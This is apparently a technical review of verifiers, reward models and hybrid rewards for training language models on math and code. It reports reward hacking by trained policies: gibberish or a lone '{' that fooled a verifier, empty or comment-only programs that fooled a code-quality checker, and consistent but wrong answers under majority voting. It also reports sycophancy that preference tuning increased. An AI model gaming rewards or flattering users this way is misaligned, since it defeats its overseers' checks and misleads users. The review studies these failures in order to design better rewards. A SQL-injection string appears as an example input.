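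That seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 ablation, in which the general reward model was the best starting point, but both can be true. A general reward model may be a better starting point than an untrained value model and still be poor at predicting whether a half-finished solution will turn out right. If Ai2's suspicion is correct, PPO lacked the verifier's pass/fail results on individual solutions, which preference pairs carry only in weakened form. The rerun doesn't settle whether Ai2 is right, because GRPO removes the value model and Ai2 did not publish a run with the other starting point.

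### Olmo 3 and cheaper labels

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning and ordinary chat versions of Ai2's next model, both of which keep the order of fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The main change in the preference stage is "delta learning", in which a much stronger model supplies the chosen answer, a much weaker one supplies the rejected answer, and nobody compares the two. Yu and colleagues had labeled their code pairs by the same rule. On math problems, many of the labels will match a verifier's, but they will also reflect differences in style between the two models.

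According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 consists of 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 chose the winner and loser from a pool of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs of longer conversations. This breakdown is by labeling method, so it doesn't show how many pairs are math or code. DPO trains on all of the pairs directly, without a reward model, although preference pairs in this lineage were first collected to train one. The last training stage again takes its reward from verifiers.

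The preference pairs also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, and training with the verifier did not undo this. In the same study, the rate of such agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through RLVR. When the researchers trained on only one kind of pair, delta-learning pairs produced more of this behavior than GPT-judged ones. A verifier that checks final answers does little to reduce the behavior, which rarely affects the reward on a math problem that includes no user opinion.

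## Where math answer checkers fail and what a learned score adds

The verifiers in Ai2's recipes compare a final answer with a reference answer, and they are seldom wrong on grade-school arithmetic. On harder problems, the answers are fractions, intervals, sets and formulas, and the verifier must check whether two different expressions are equivalent. It can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Either mistake gives the policy a wrong reward in RLVR, and if a developer uses the verifier to label preference pairs, it also puts a wrong label in the reward model's training data.

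### Extracting, normalizing and comparing

A math checker extracts the final answer from the text, normalizes it by removing differences that don't matter, and compares the result with the reference answer. If a solution to the prime-number problem ends with "The sum is 77.", the checker has to find the 77, drop the full stop and match the number. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) examines these three steps in four widely used programs.

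Loose answer extraction can make a checker accept wrong answers. In a test with 120 wrong math answers, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that a checker that reads the first number in the response accepted 100 of them. Requiring an explicit final-answer marker reduced this to 28, and stricter matching of the number reduced it to zero. But a checker that requires a marker also rejects correct solutions that leave it out. This problem tends to fade in RLVR because the policy learns to write the marker, but it persists in a fixed set of answers collected for preference pairs.

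To test normalization, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Most failures had little to do with mathematics. With the default setting of Math-Verify, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures, most often a trailing full stop or line break. Models don't produce these variations in the same proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for real training runs.

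The comparison step can be too strict or too loose. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 45° when the reference is π/4. One of Xin's four checkers was too loose. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference was 10,000. It accepted off-by-one answers only when the reference was 10,000 or more, but that is still a problem for counting questions, where being off by one is a common mistake.

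### How a reward model compares

On ordinary training problems, rule-based checkers reject correct answers much more often than they accept wrong ones. Huang and colleagues ran three of these checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's judgment as the standard. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. The checkers recognized 92% to 95% of the correct answers on MATH, 78% to 88% on a harder set called Skywork-OR1, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

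*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a hybrid reward called HERO, compared checkers with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model specialized for math, on 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. Three language models each answered every problem, giving 750 answers. Tao and colleagues counted an answer as accepted by the reward model if its score reached a threshold.

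| Judge | Sees the reference? | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, as built into the training library verl | Yes | 68.4% | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Math-Verify, called directly | Yes | 38.6% | 1.6% | 37.0 |
| verl's math_reward checker | Yes | 10.1% | 0.3% | 9.8 |
| general-verifier, a small language model | Yes | 49.5% | 6.3% | 43.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | No | 91.7% | 46.4% | 45.3 |
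| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | No | 84.2% | 33.5% | 50.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | No | 73.8% | 23.9% | 49.9 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | No | 62.4% | 18.1% | 44.3 |

With a threshold of 1, the reward model accepted far more correct answers than any checker, but it also accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold to 7 lowered the acceptance rate by 29 percentage points for correct answers and 28 for wrong ones. At that setting, the model accepted fewer correct answers than the best checker and almost one in five wrong answers. It was less accurate than the best checker at every threshold.

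The last column shows how much more often a correct answer earns the reward than a wrong one. If the errors are random, the learning signal shrinks in proportion as this difference gets smaller, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. By this measure, the reward model with a threshold of 3 did better than three of the four judges that could see the reference. It had learned something about correctness that carried over to answers in unusual forms, even though most math reward models are trained on problems with easily checked answers, as Tao and colleagues note.

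A single threshold also puts the reward model at a disadvantage, because its scores aren't comparable across problems. The model's error rates also depend heavily on the data. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The 250 problems are deliberately difficult, since Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compiled them in *TinyV* from problems that tend to cause false negatives.

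### What checker errors do to preference pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and labels them with the best checker in the table. It accepts 342 of the 500 correct answers and rejects the other 158 (31.6%), along with all 500 wrong answers. So 158 of the 658 rejected answers, or 24%, are correct. The even split is close to the real data, since Tao and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about 52% of their 750 answers were correct.

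If the developer pairs accepted answers with rejected ones at random, the chosen answer is always correct, but the rejected answer is also correct in about one pair in four. These pairs teach the reward model to prefer answers in a form that the checker can read, since that is the only consistent difference between the two sides. With the checker that accepts only 10.1% of correct answers, 47% of the rejected answers would be correct.

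The problem gets worse as the model that writes the answers improves. If a fraction p of the answers is correct and the checker misses a fraction m of those without accepting any wrong ones, the share of correct answers among the rejected is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If a checker rejects 5% of correct answers and all wrong ones, about 5% of the answers it rejects are actually correct when half of all answers are correct. That share rises to 31% when nine in ten answers are correct, because there are fewer wrong answers to reject.

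In real datasets, a similar share of rejected answers is correct. Xu and colleagues took 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and asked two language models to judge them again. The models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. In *StudyBench* (2026), a language model judged 29.3% of the answers a checker had rejected to be equivalent to the reference answer. That checker recognized only about 30% of correct answers, but the share of rejected answers that were correct stayed lower because only 37% of all the answers were correct.

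Developers usually pair answers to the same problem, which changes the effect of checker errors. Suppose all eight solutions to the prime-number problem are correct, but two write the result as "seventy-seven" and the checker rejects them. There should be no pairs, but the checker produces 6 × 2 = 12 pairs whose solutions differ only in how they present the answer. If the reference answer has an awkward form, the checker may reject all eight solutions, and the problem drops out of the training data. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures cluster by problem. The share of bad pairs may therefore be lower than 24%, but the remaining pairs will underrepresent problems with complicated answers.

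A reward model would be a worse labeler than this checker, even though it would miss fewer correct answers. With AceMath-7B-RM at a threshold of 1 and the same random pairing, about 58% of the pairs would have a correct answer on the chosen side and a wrong one on the rejected side, compared with 76% for the checker. In 4% to 5% of the pairs, the order would be reversed. A better solution is to have a language model compare the answers the checker rejected with the reference before making the pairs. Those answers are already written, so no policy can learn to exploit the language model's errors.

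### Adding a language model to the checker

In RLVR, false negatives waste training problems. Xu and colleagues found that early in a run on difficult problems, the checker marked all eight attempts wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. For the 15% of prompts that made up the difference, the policy had solved the problem but learned nothing from it.

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers the rule-based checker rejects. They fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples of right and wrong answers, and using it added 6% to training time. With TinyV, a policy built on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 58.6% to 68.7% on the 250 hard-to-check problems. Its average on three ordinary math tests rose by only 0.2 points, while a more math-focused policy's average rose by 1.6. TinyV therefore helps mostly on the kind of problem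 it was designed for. The training problems also favored TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose ones that had caused false negatives. But they graded the ordinary tests with the rule-based checker, which may have missed some of the improvement.

Huang and colleagues obtained a broader gain with a similar arrangement. They used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for the second check. The policy's average over six math benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3, and training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began earning the reward with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's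 assessment of the same answers fell, and training eventually collapsed.

A more accurate verifier can therefore be a worse reward. False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because the policy can often learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a verifier that rejected every answer in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, though later than usual. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some area of math, the policy can't avoid the error and has nothing to learn from in that area.

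Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without writing out reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunities to mislead the judge. An ordinary reward model doesn't write out reasoning either, but it may still be easier to mislead than xVerify because it has to assess a solution without knowing the correct answer, while xVerify only has to decide whether two answers match.

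### Can a verifier that sees the answer replace the pairs?

Recognizing that two expressions are equivalent is usually much easier than solving the problem, and current language models can do it without special training. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, using answers such as equations, matrices and piecewise functions. On 168 difficult cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed, Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, and Math-Verify did so 6% of the time. Because of how the cases were chosen, the 6% is not Math-Verify's normal accuracy.

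The choice of verifier made a large difference in training when the answers were complicated. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 13.3 across science and math tests before training. Its average rose to 16.3 when trained with rewards from Math-Verify and to 31.8 with those from GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI that compared each answer with the reference. With a different training set of mostly numerical answers, the averages were 28.7 with Math-Verify and 30.5 with GPT-OSS-120B. The first comparison probably favors GPT-OSS-120B somewhat, because the same model had produced the reference answers by majority vote.

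For checkable prompts, a strong verifier that compares answers with a reference removes most of the reason to use a learned score that doesn't see the reference. The verifier needs a reference answer but no preference pairs, and it fixes the false negatives that make rule-based checkers unreliable on harder problems.

In a second set of experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues tested what happens when the reference is missing. They trained Qwen3-32B to judge answers written by the policy, a much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The policy wrote 16 answers per problem, and GPT-OSS-120B marked each one right or wrong. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge to reason about each answer and give it the same mark. They trained one version of the judge with the reference and one without it. They then trained the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers a symbolic checker can't grade reliably, using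 rewards from different judges.

| Source of the reward | Sees the reference? | Average on five math contests | Physics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | No | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Skywork V2, a general reward model with 8 billion parameters | No | 36.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own answers | No | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, without training as a judge | No | 41.9 | 16.5 |
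| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Math-Verify | Yes | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, without training as a judge | Yes | 41.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 43.2 | 19.4 |

The two ordinary reward models barely improved the policy, although both had trained on math. Qwen3-1.7B, though much smaller, did better as a judge of its own answers, so size alone doesn't explain the judges' advantage. The judges can reason before they give a score.

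Letting the judge see the reference answer made little difference to the policy. On held-out answers, the trained judge was right 92% of the time with the reference and about 82% without it, but the two policies' contest scores differed by no more than 0.2 points. A likely reason is that a 32-billion-parameter judge can solve many of the problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy is practicing on. This advantage disappears when the policy is as capable as its judge. Training Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own answers brought no further gain, and its average fell from 38.8 to 37.8.

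Without the reference, training the judge raised the contest average by 1.5 points, but 1.3 of those came from a single contest, so the evidence that training helps is weaker than the average suggests. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the judge on other models' answers instead of the policy's own, the average was about a point lower than with no judge training. If the benefit is real, it depends on training with answers like those the judge will later score, whereas most general reward models train on a fixed set of pairs written by other models. The judge also learned from 18,774 single answers marked right or wrong, not from preference pairs.

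Tao and colleagues' training runs show that an ordinary reward model can do much better than a checker on hard-to-check problems. They started from a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 48.2 on four ordinary math tests, and trained it on 2,000 such problems. Rewards from AceMath-7B-RM raised the average to 55.1, while rewards from the best checker in their comparison lowered it to 47.4, probably because the checker often gave a whole group of answers the same reward, which learned scores hardly ever do. When they trained on 2,000 easily checked problems instead, the checker did better, with an average of 58.3 compared with 56.4 for the reward model. With a second, weaker starting model, the reward model was ahead on both sets of problems, but by less than a point.

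Aggarwal and colleagues' policy had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so it probably had less left to gain from a reward model. Neither study included an untrained reward model as a control, so part of the seven-point gain may come from practice, as in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Because AceMath-7B-RM is a specialist trained on a large amount of math data, its results don't show how much a general reward model gains from having some math pairs in its training data.

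### Problems with no reference answer

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, so a judge has to work out for itself whether a solution is right. This is hardest on difficult problems, where help is most needed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without references rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger, presumably because their mistakes were more convincing. A reward model trained on pairs from older, weaker models is likely to have the same difficulty.

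Developers can also do without a judge by treating the policy's most common answer as the reference. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so most of them fail to match a wrong majority answer and correctly receive no reward. But over longer runs, the policy can learn to give consistent answers rather than correct ones. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Checking the majority answer with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, gave results about as good as using real reference answers.

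Majority voting doesn't work for written proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested language models on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of them invalid. Models with an ordinary prompt repeatedly approved some of the flawed proofs and rejected some valid ones over minor points. An agent that checked each step separately found the error in all 10 invalid proofs and approved 8 of the 11 valid ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that checking individual steps carefully matters more here than having a general sense of what a good proof looks like. Ordinary preference pairs provide little training in checking steps because they only mark one whole solution as better than another.

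## What unit tests leave out in code

Unit tests, the usual verifier for code, leave two gaps. First, they may cover too little, so a buggy program passes. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but it starts its search from 0. It passes tests on [3, 1, 2] and [5] but returns 0 for [−4, −2], so adding a test on that list would catch the mistake.

The second gap is that tests check what a program returns, not how it is written. Both of these functions look up a user in a database by name:

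```python
def find_user_a(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'").fetchone()

def find_user_b(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchone()
```

Both functions find "alice" and "bob", so they pass the same tests. But the first function pastes the name into the database command, and anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets another user's record. The second function sends the name separately, so the database treats it as plain text. A developer who thinks of this attack can write a test for it, and can also time a program that seems slow, but testing whether the next programmer will understand the code is much harder.

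The second gap is still large. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) combines a review of 628 studies with new experiments. On SusVibes, a set of coding tasks from real repositories, the leading models of October 2026 had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. Across thirteen models, the stronger ones wrote cleaner and safer code, but it was hardly any faster.

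### Predicting test results without running the code

Weak tests make a worse reward. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, using the test results as the reward. It averaged 37.0 on four coding benchmarks. The same policy averaged 33.5 when trained on nearly twice as much data from KodCode, where a program had generated the problems and tests. The problems also differ between the two datasets, so the tests may not account for the whole gap.

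Zhu and colleagues then built a reward model that needs no tests once it is trained. From the programs that the policy had written during test-based training, they paired those that passed every test with those that failed at least one. They gave a reward of zero to any answer whose code could not be parsed. The table shows average benchmark scores after training on the 24,000 verified problems.

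| Source of the reward | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Test results | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork V2, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| Zeng and colleagues' code reward model | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues' code reward model | 38.6 | 43.4 |

The pairs record only test results, yet the reward model trained on them worked better than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues credit its graded scores, which can separate two programs even when both fail. Unlike the other two reward models, it had also been trained on programs much like those it would score. This result weakens the argument that pass/fail pairs are useless wherever tests exist. But the advantage for the smaller policy was only 1.6 points, and producing the pairs first requires a full run of test-based training.

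A reasoning judge can also predict test results. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) used GRPO to train judges to pick the one program that passed every test from a list of two to five. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time. The best judge, with 14 billion parameters, was right 88% of the time on new problems, but only 67% of the time when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. The corresponding figures for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters were 50% and 41%.

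Venkatkrishna and colleagues also had 21 judges choose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. A random choice was right 15.6% of the time, and running the real tests raised this to 26.2%. The judges were right between 16.6% and 24.8% of the time, so the best one achieved almost nine tenths of that gain without running any code. However, contest problems already have tests. Venkatkrishna and colleagues acknowledge that such judges would be most useful on code that is hard to run, but they could not test the judges on such code.

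Both projects address missing or weak tests. Their labels still come from tests, so a model that predicted those labels perfectly would not necessarily score `find_user_b` above `find_user_a`.

### Pairs from developers' own changes

*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses pairs with a different kind of label. Many of the pairs come from commits, which are recorded code changes, on GitHub. If a developer rewrites a function to close a security hole, the new version becomes the chosen answer and the old version becomes the rejected one. A change was used only if several language models agreed that it had a single clear purpose. A model then wrote an instruction to serve as the prompt.

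They used such commits, along with existing datasets, to build a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages: C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The pairs cover five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory efficiency, readability and maintainability, and security. The benchmark included only commits from changes that a reputable project had accepted and not reversed, so at least one other developer had probably approved each change.

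Paul and colleagues tested more than 50 reward models for code, math and general use. They also trained their own models, with 600 million to 32 billion parameters, first on about 110,000 general pairs and then on more than 350,000 code pairs. The table shows how often some of the models preferred the better program, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
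|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Athene, 70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis, 0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis, 8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis, 32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

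Every existing model in the table does worse on the other four criteria than on correctness. Paul and colleagues call current reward models largely unusable for these criteria and often no better than random. That description fits Zeng and colleagues' model, which was trained only on pairs labeled by tests, but it is too harsh for the best general models, which judge readability and security correctly about three-quarters of the time. Almost all the models do worst on speed.

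The smallest Themis model beats Athene, which is more than 100 times its size, in every category except correctness. Some of this advantage probably comes from training data that resembles the benchmark, because Paul and colleagues mined commits for both in much the same way, although they used different repositories and earlier commits for training. The memory scores are less precise than the others because that category has only 289 pairs.

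Reward models that write out a judgment did badly on this benchmark, and some preferred the better program less than half the time. Paul and colleagues attribute this to the models' coarse scores, which can't separate two similar programs. Venkatkrishna and colleagues' judges avoid this problem because they compare the programs side by side and only have to name the best one.

### How much mixing criteria and languages helped

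Paul and colleagues also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on the pairs for one criterion at a time. This directly tests whether pairs about correctness teach a reward model anything else.

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
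| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

Trained only on correctness pairs, the model judged correctness almost as well as the full version did. But it was not much better than chance at judging speed and readability, and did worse on both than the general Skywork model of the same size. Developers therefore can't rely on pass/fail pairs to teach a reward model to recognize fast or readable code.

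Mixing the criteria improved results on all five. Compared with the model trained only on the matching pairs, the full version gained about 1 point each on correctness and speed, 6 on security, 8 on memory and 15 on readability. It also trained on far more pairs, so part of the gain may come from the amount of data rather than from transfer between criteria.

The single-criterion results also help rule out the possibility that a reward model could succeed just by recognizing edited code, which is always the better program in a pair from a commit. If recognizing edits were enough, a model trained on readability pairs would also have scored well on security, where most pairs also come from commits. The readability model scored only 67.7% on security, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on security pairs.

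During training, most prompts named the pair's criterion. Leaving this out lowered overall accuracy from 89.8% to 87.9%. General reward models usually receive no such instruction, and the small drop suggests that they could still learn all five criteria from the pairs. Training five separate models and merging their weights worked much worse, at 77.1%.

Paul and colleagues tested the effect of mixing programming languages while holding the number of pairs at 50,000. Training on all eight languages gave an overall accuracy of 85.3%, compared with 81.4% for Java alone and 78.6% for Python alone. On Java and on Python, the mixed model scored less than a point below the model trained only on that language. The Python-only model reached 86.0% on Python and 69.5% on C#, while the mixed model reached 85.2% on Python and 82.9% on C#.

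### Measuring quality without pairs

Static checkers, like preference pairs, can be used to reward qualities that tests miss. They read a program without running it and report likely problems. Pylint, a popular static checker for Python, looks for undefined names, code that can never run, unused variables, poor style and excessive complexity, and combines its findings into a score of up to 10. Computing this score doesn't require a second answer for comparison or a trained reward model.

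In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used this score as the entire reward for two diffusion language models. These models fill in a masked answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The table shows the share of problems the models solved after training. A problem counts as solved only if three separate attempts all pass the tests.

| Model | Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
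|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | Test results | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| DiffuCoder | Pylint score | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| DiffuCoder | Answer contains code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Test results | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Dream-Coder | Pylint score | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Dream-Coder | Answer contains code | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |

DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher on HumanEval, or about 22 problems, when the reward was the Pylint score than when it was test results. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model passed so few tests on the training problems that test results gave it almost no signal. But a reward for any answer that contained code gained 11.3 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on what Pylint measures. The gains on the other two benchmarks were below one point, and Dream-Coder improved little. The result shows that test results can be a poor reward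 when a model nearly always fails, but not that static checks measure correctness better. The benchmarks measure only correctness, so the result also doesn't show that the code became more readable.

Other tools can measure speed and security. *RLPF* (2026) includes measured running time in the reward, after finding that training on correctness alone leaves many passing programs slow. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a score from Bandit, a static checker for security problems in Python. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged no problems in any program, so every program got the same security score.

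Paul and colleagues point out that static checkers, which look for known patterns, miss security holes that depend on the rest of the system. Static checkers are also easy to exploit. In the REAL project, which Kadam describes, a policy rewarded only for code quality learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no faults for a checker to find. Developers therefore combine code-quality rewards with test results.

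### Whether the pairs improve a policy

Themis shows that a reward model can learn these qualities, but Paul and colleagues did not train a policy with it. The PPO runs on RewardBench 2 showed that a higher benchmark score often doesn't improve the trained policy. Paul and colleagues did have Themis rank 40 programs per problem, and the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as Zhu and colleagues' model of the same size. That ranking measured only correctness, so it doesn't show that Themis can pick out the most readable or secure of several working programs.

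Kadam built pairs in which both programs pass the tests but the chosen one has fewer findings from static checkers, so the label reflects only quality. Kadam used DPO on these pairs to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, and for comparison trained the same models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and had no findings. In the table, each model writes four programs per task, and one is selected by a ranking based on the visible tests and the checkers.

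| Measure | 31B: untrained | 31B: DPO | 31B: GRPO | 26B: untrained | 26B: DPO | 26B: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 15.1 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| Programs with a security issue (%) | 35.6 | 28.5 | 27.7 | 38.3 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Readability and maintainability, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 (1–5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.19 | 4.44 |
| Working programs that withstood real attacks (%) | 40.1 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 37.1 | 35.9 | 38.5 |

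Training on the pairs clearly reduced the problems that static checkers report, which are counted in the first two rows. DPO made almost no difference to the last two rows, which don't rely on the checkers, and two people who rated a sample of the programs also saw no clear improvement. The policies had learned to avoid what the checkers look for, but that doesn't necessarily make code easier to read or harder to attack.

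GRPO, which used no pairs, reduced the checkers' findings more than DPO did. Code quality pairs labeled by a program therefore have the same weakness as math pairs labeled by an answer checker: a developer can use the program directly instead. The case for code pairs is strongest when the label records a judgment that no available program can make, such as a reviewer's decision to accept a clearer version of a function.

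There is still little evidence that such pairs improve a policy. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured any quality besides correctness and the one they were trying to improve. CodeUltraFeedback, an earlier collection of code preferences, measured its gains with GPT-3.5, the same model that had labeled the training data. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests are available and learned preferences for secondary goals. Themis makes this approach more practical, but someone still has to train a policy with it and have people assess the resulting code or test it with real attacks.

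## Combining a verdict and a score for the same answer

A hybrid reward combines a verifier's verdict with a reward model's score. The verdict is more reliable, but it is the same for all accepted answers, so it gives GRPO no training signal when every answer passes. The score can separate those answers, but it can also be high for a wrong one. Masud and colleagues recommend that, where possible, learned preferences count only for code that already runs correctly. Other formulas also count the score for wrong answers, and published results conflict on whether that helps.

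### Five formulas and one example

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the prime-number problem. Two are correct, and the reward model scores them 1 and 4. The other two are wrong and score 5 and 0. The one that scores 5 might be a tidy solution that counts 1 as a prime. In the formulas below, v is the verdict (1 if the verifier accepts the answer, 0 if it doesn't) and s is the reward model's score.

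The simplest hybrid reward is a weighted sum. With equal weights, it is v + s.

With a gate, the score counts only if the answer passes. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards code with v + v·s′, where v is the verdict and s′ is a score between 0 and 1, and adds a point for correct formatting. Masud and colleagues' survey calls this method Posterior-GRPO. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses the product v·s′, which needs no weight to balance the verdict against the score.

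*Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines the two as σ(0.5·s) + (v − 1), where σ is the sigmoid function, s is the reward model's score, and v is the verdict, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Accepted answers therefore get a combined reward between 0 and 1, and rejected answers get one between −1 and 0.

HERO, the method from Tao and colleagues, rescales the scores of accepted and rejected answers separately:

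accepted: 1 − β + 2β · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

rejected: −α + 2α · (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

Here s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest scores among answers to the same prompt with the same verdict. Accepted answers end up between 1 − β and 1 + β, and rejected ones between −α and α. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for easily checked training problems and to 0.1 otherwise.

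The table shows the reward each formula gives the four answers, where s′ = σ(0.5·s) and HERO's widths are set to 0.05. The numbers in parentheses are the advantages GRPO computes from these rewards.

| Reward | Correct, score 1 | Correct, score 4 | Wrong, score 5 | Wrong, score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Sum | 2 (−0.47) | 5 (0.94) | 5 (0.94) | 0 (−1.41) |
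| Gate | 1.62 (0.85) | 1.88 (1.14) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.99) |
| Product | 0.62 (0.64) | 0.88 (1.31) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.97) |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 0.62 (0.71) | 0.88 (1.18) | −0.08 (−0.56) | −0.50 (−1.33) |
| HERO | 0.95 (0.90) | 1.05 (1.09) | 0.05 (−0.90) | −0.05 (−1.09) |

Training on the sum makes one wrong answer more likely and one correct answer less likely. Multiplying the verdict by 10 would fix this group, because a wrong answer's total can then exceed a correct answer's only if its score is more than 10 points higher. But the scores have no upper limit. When Tao and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model's scores alone, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps. A weight large enough at the start of training may therefore be too small later.

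None of the other formulas can rank a wrong answer above a correct one, as long as HERO's two widths add up to less than 1. The Qwen formula is also a sum, since its −1 is the same for every answer and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. It keeps correct answers ahead because σ holds the score's contribution below 1, but the gap can be small. A correct answer with a score of −6 gets 0.05, and a wrong one with a score of 6 gets −0.05. HERO with widths of 0.05 always leaves a gap of at least 0.9.

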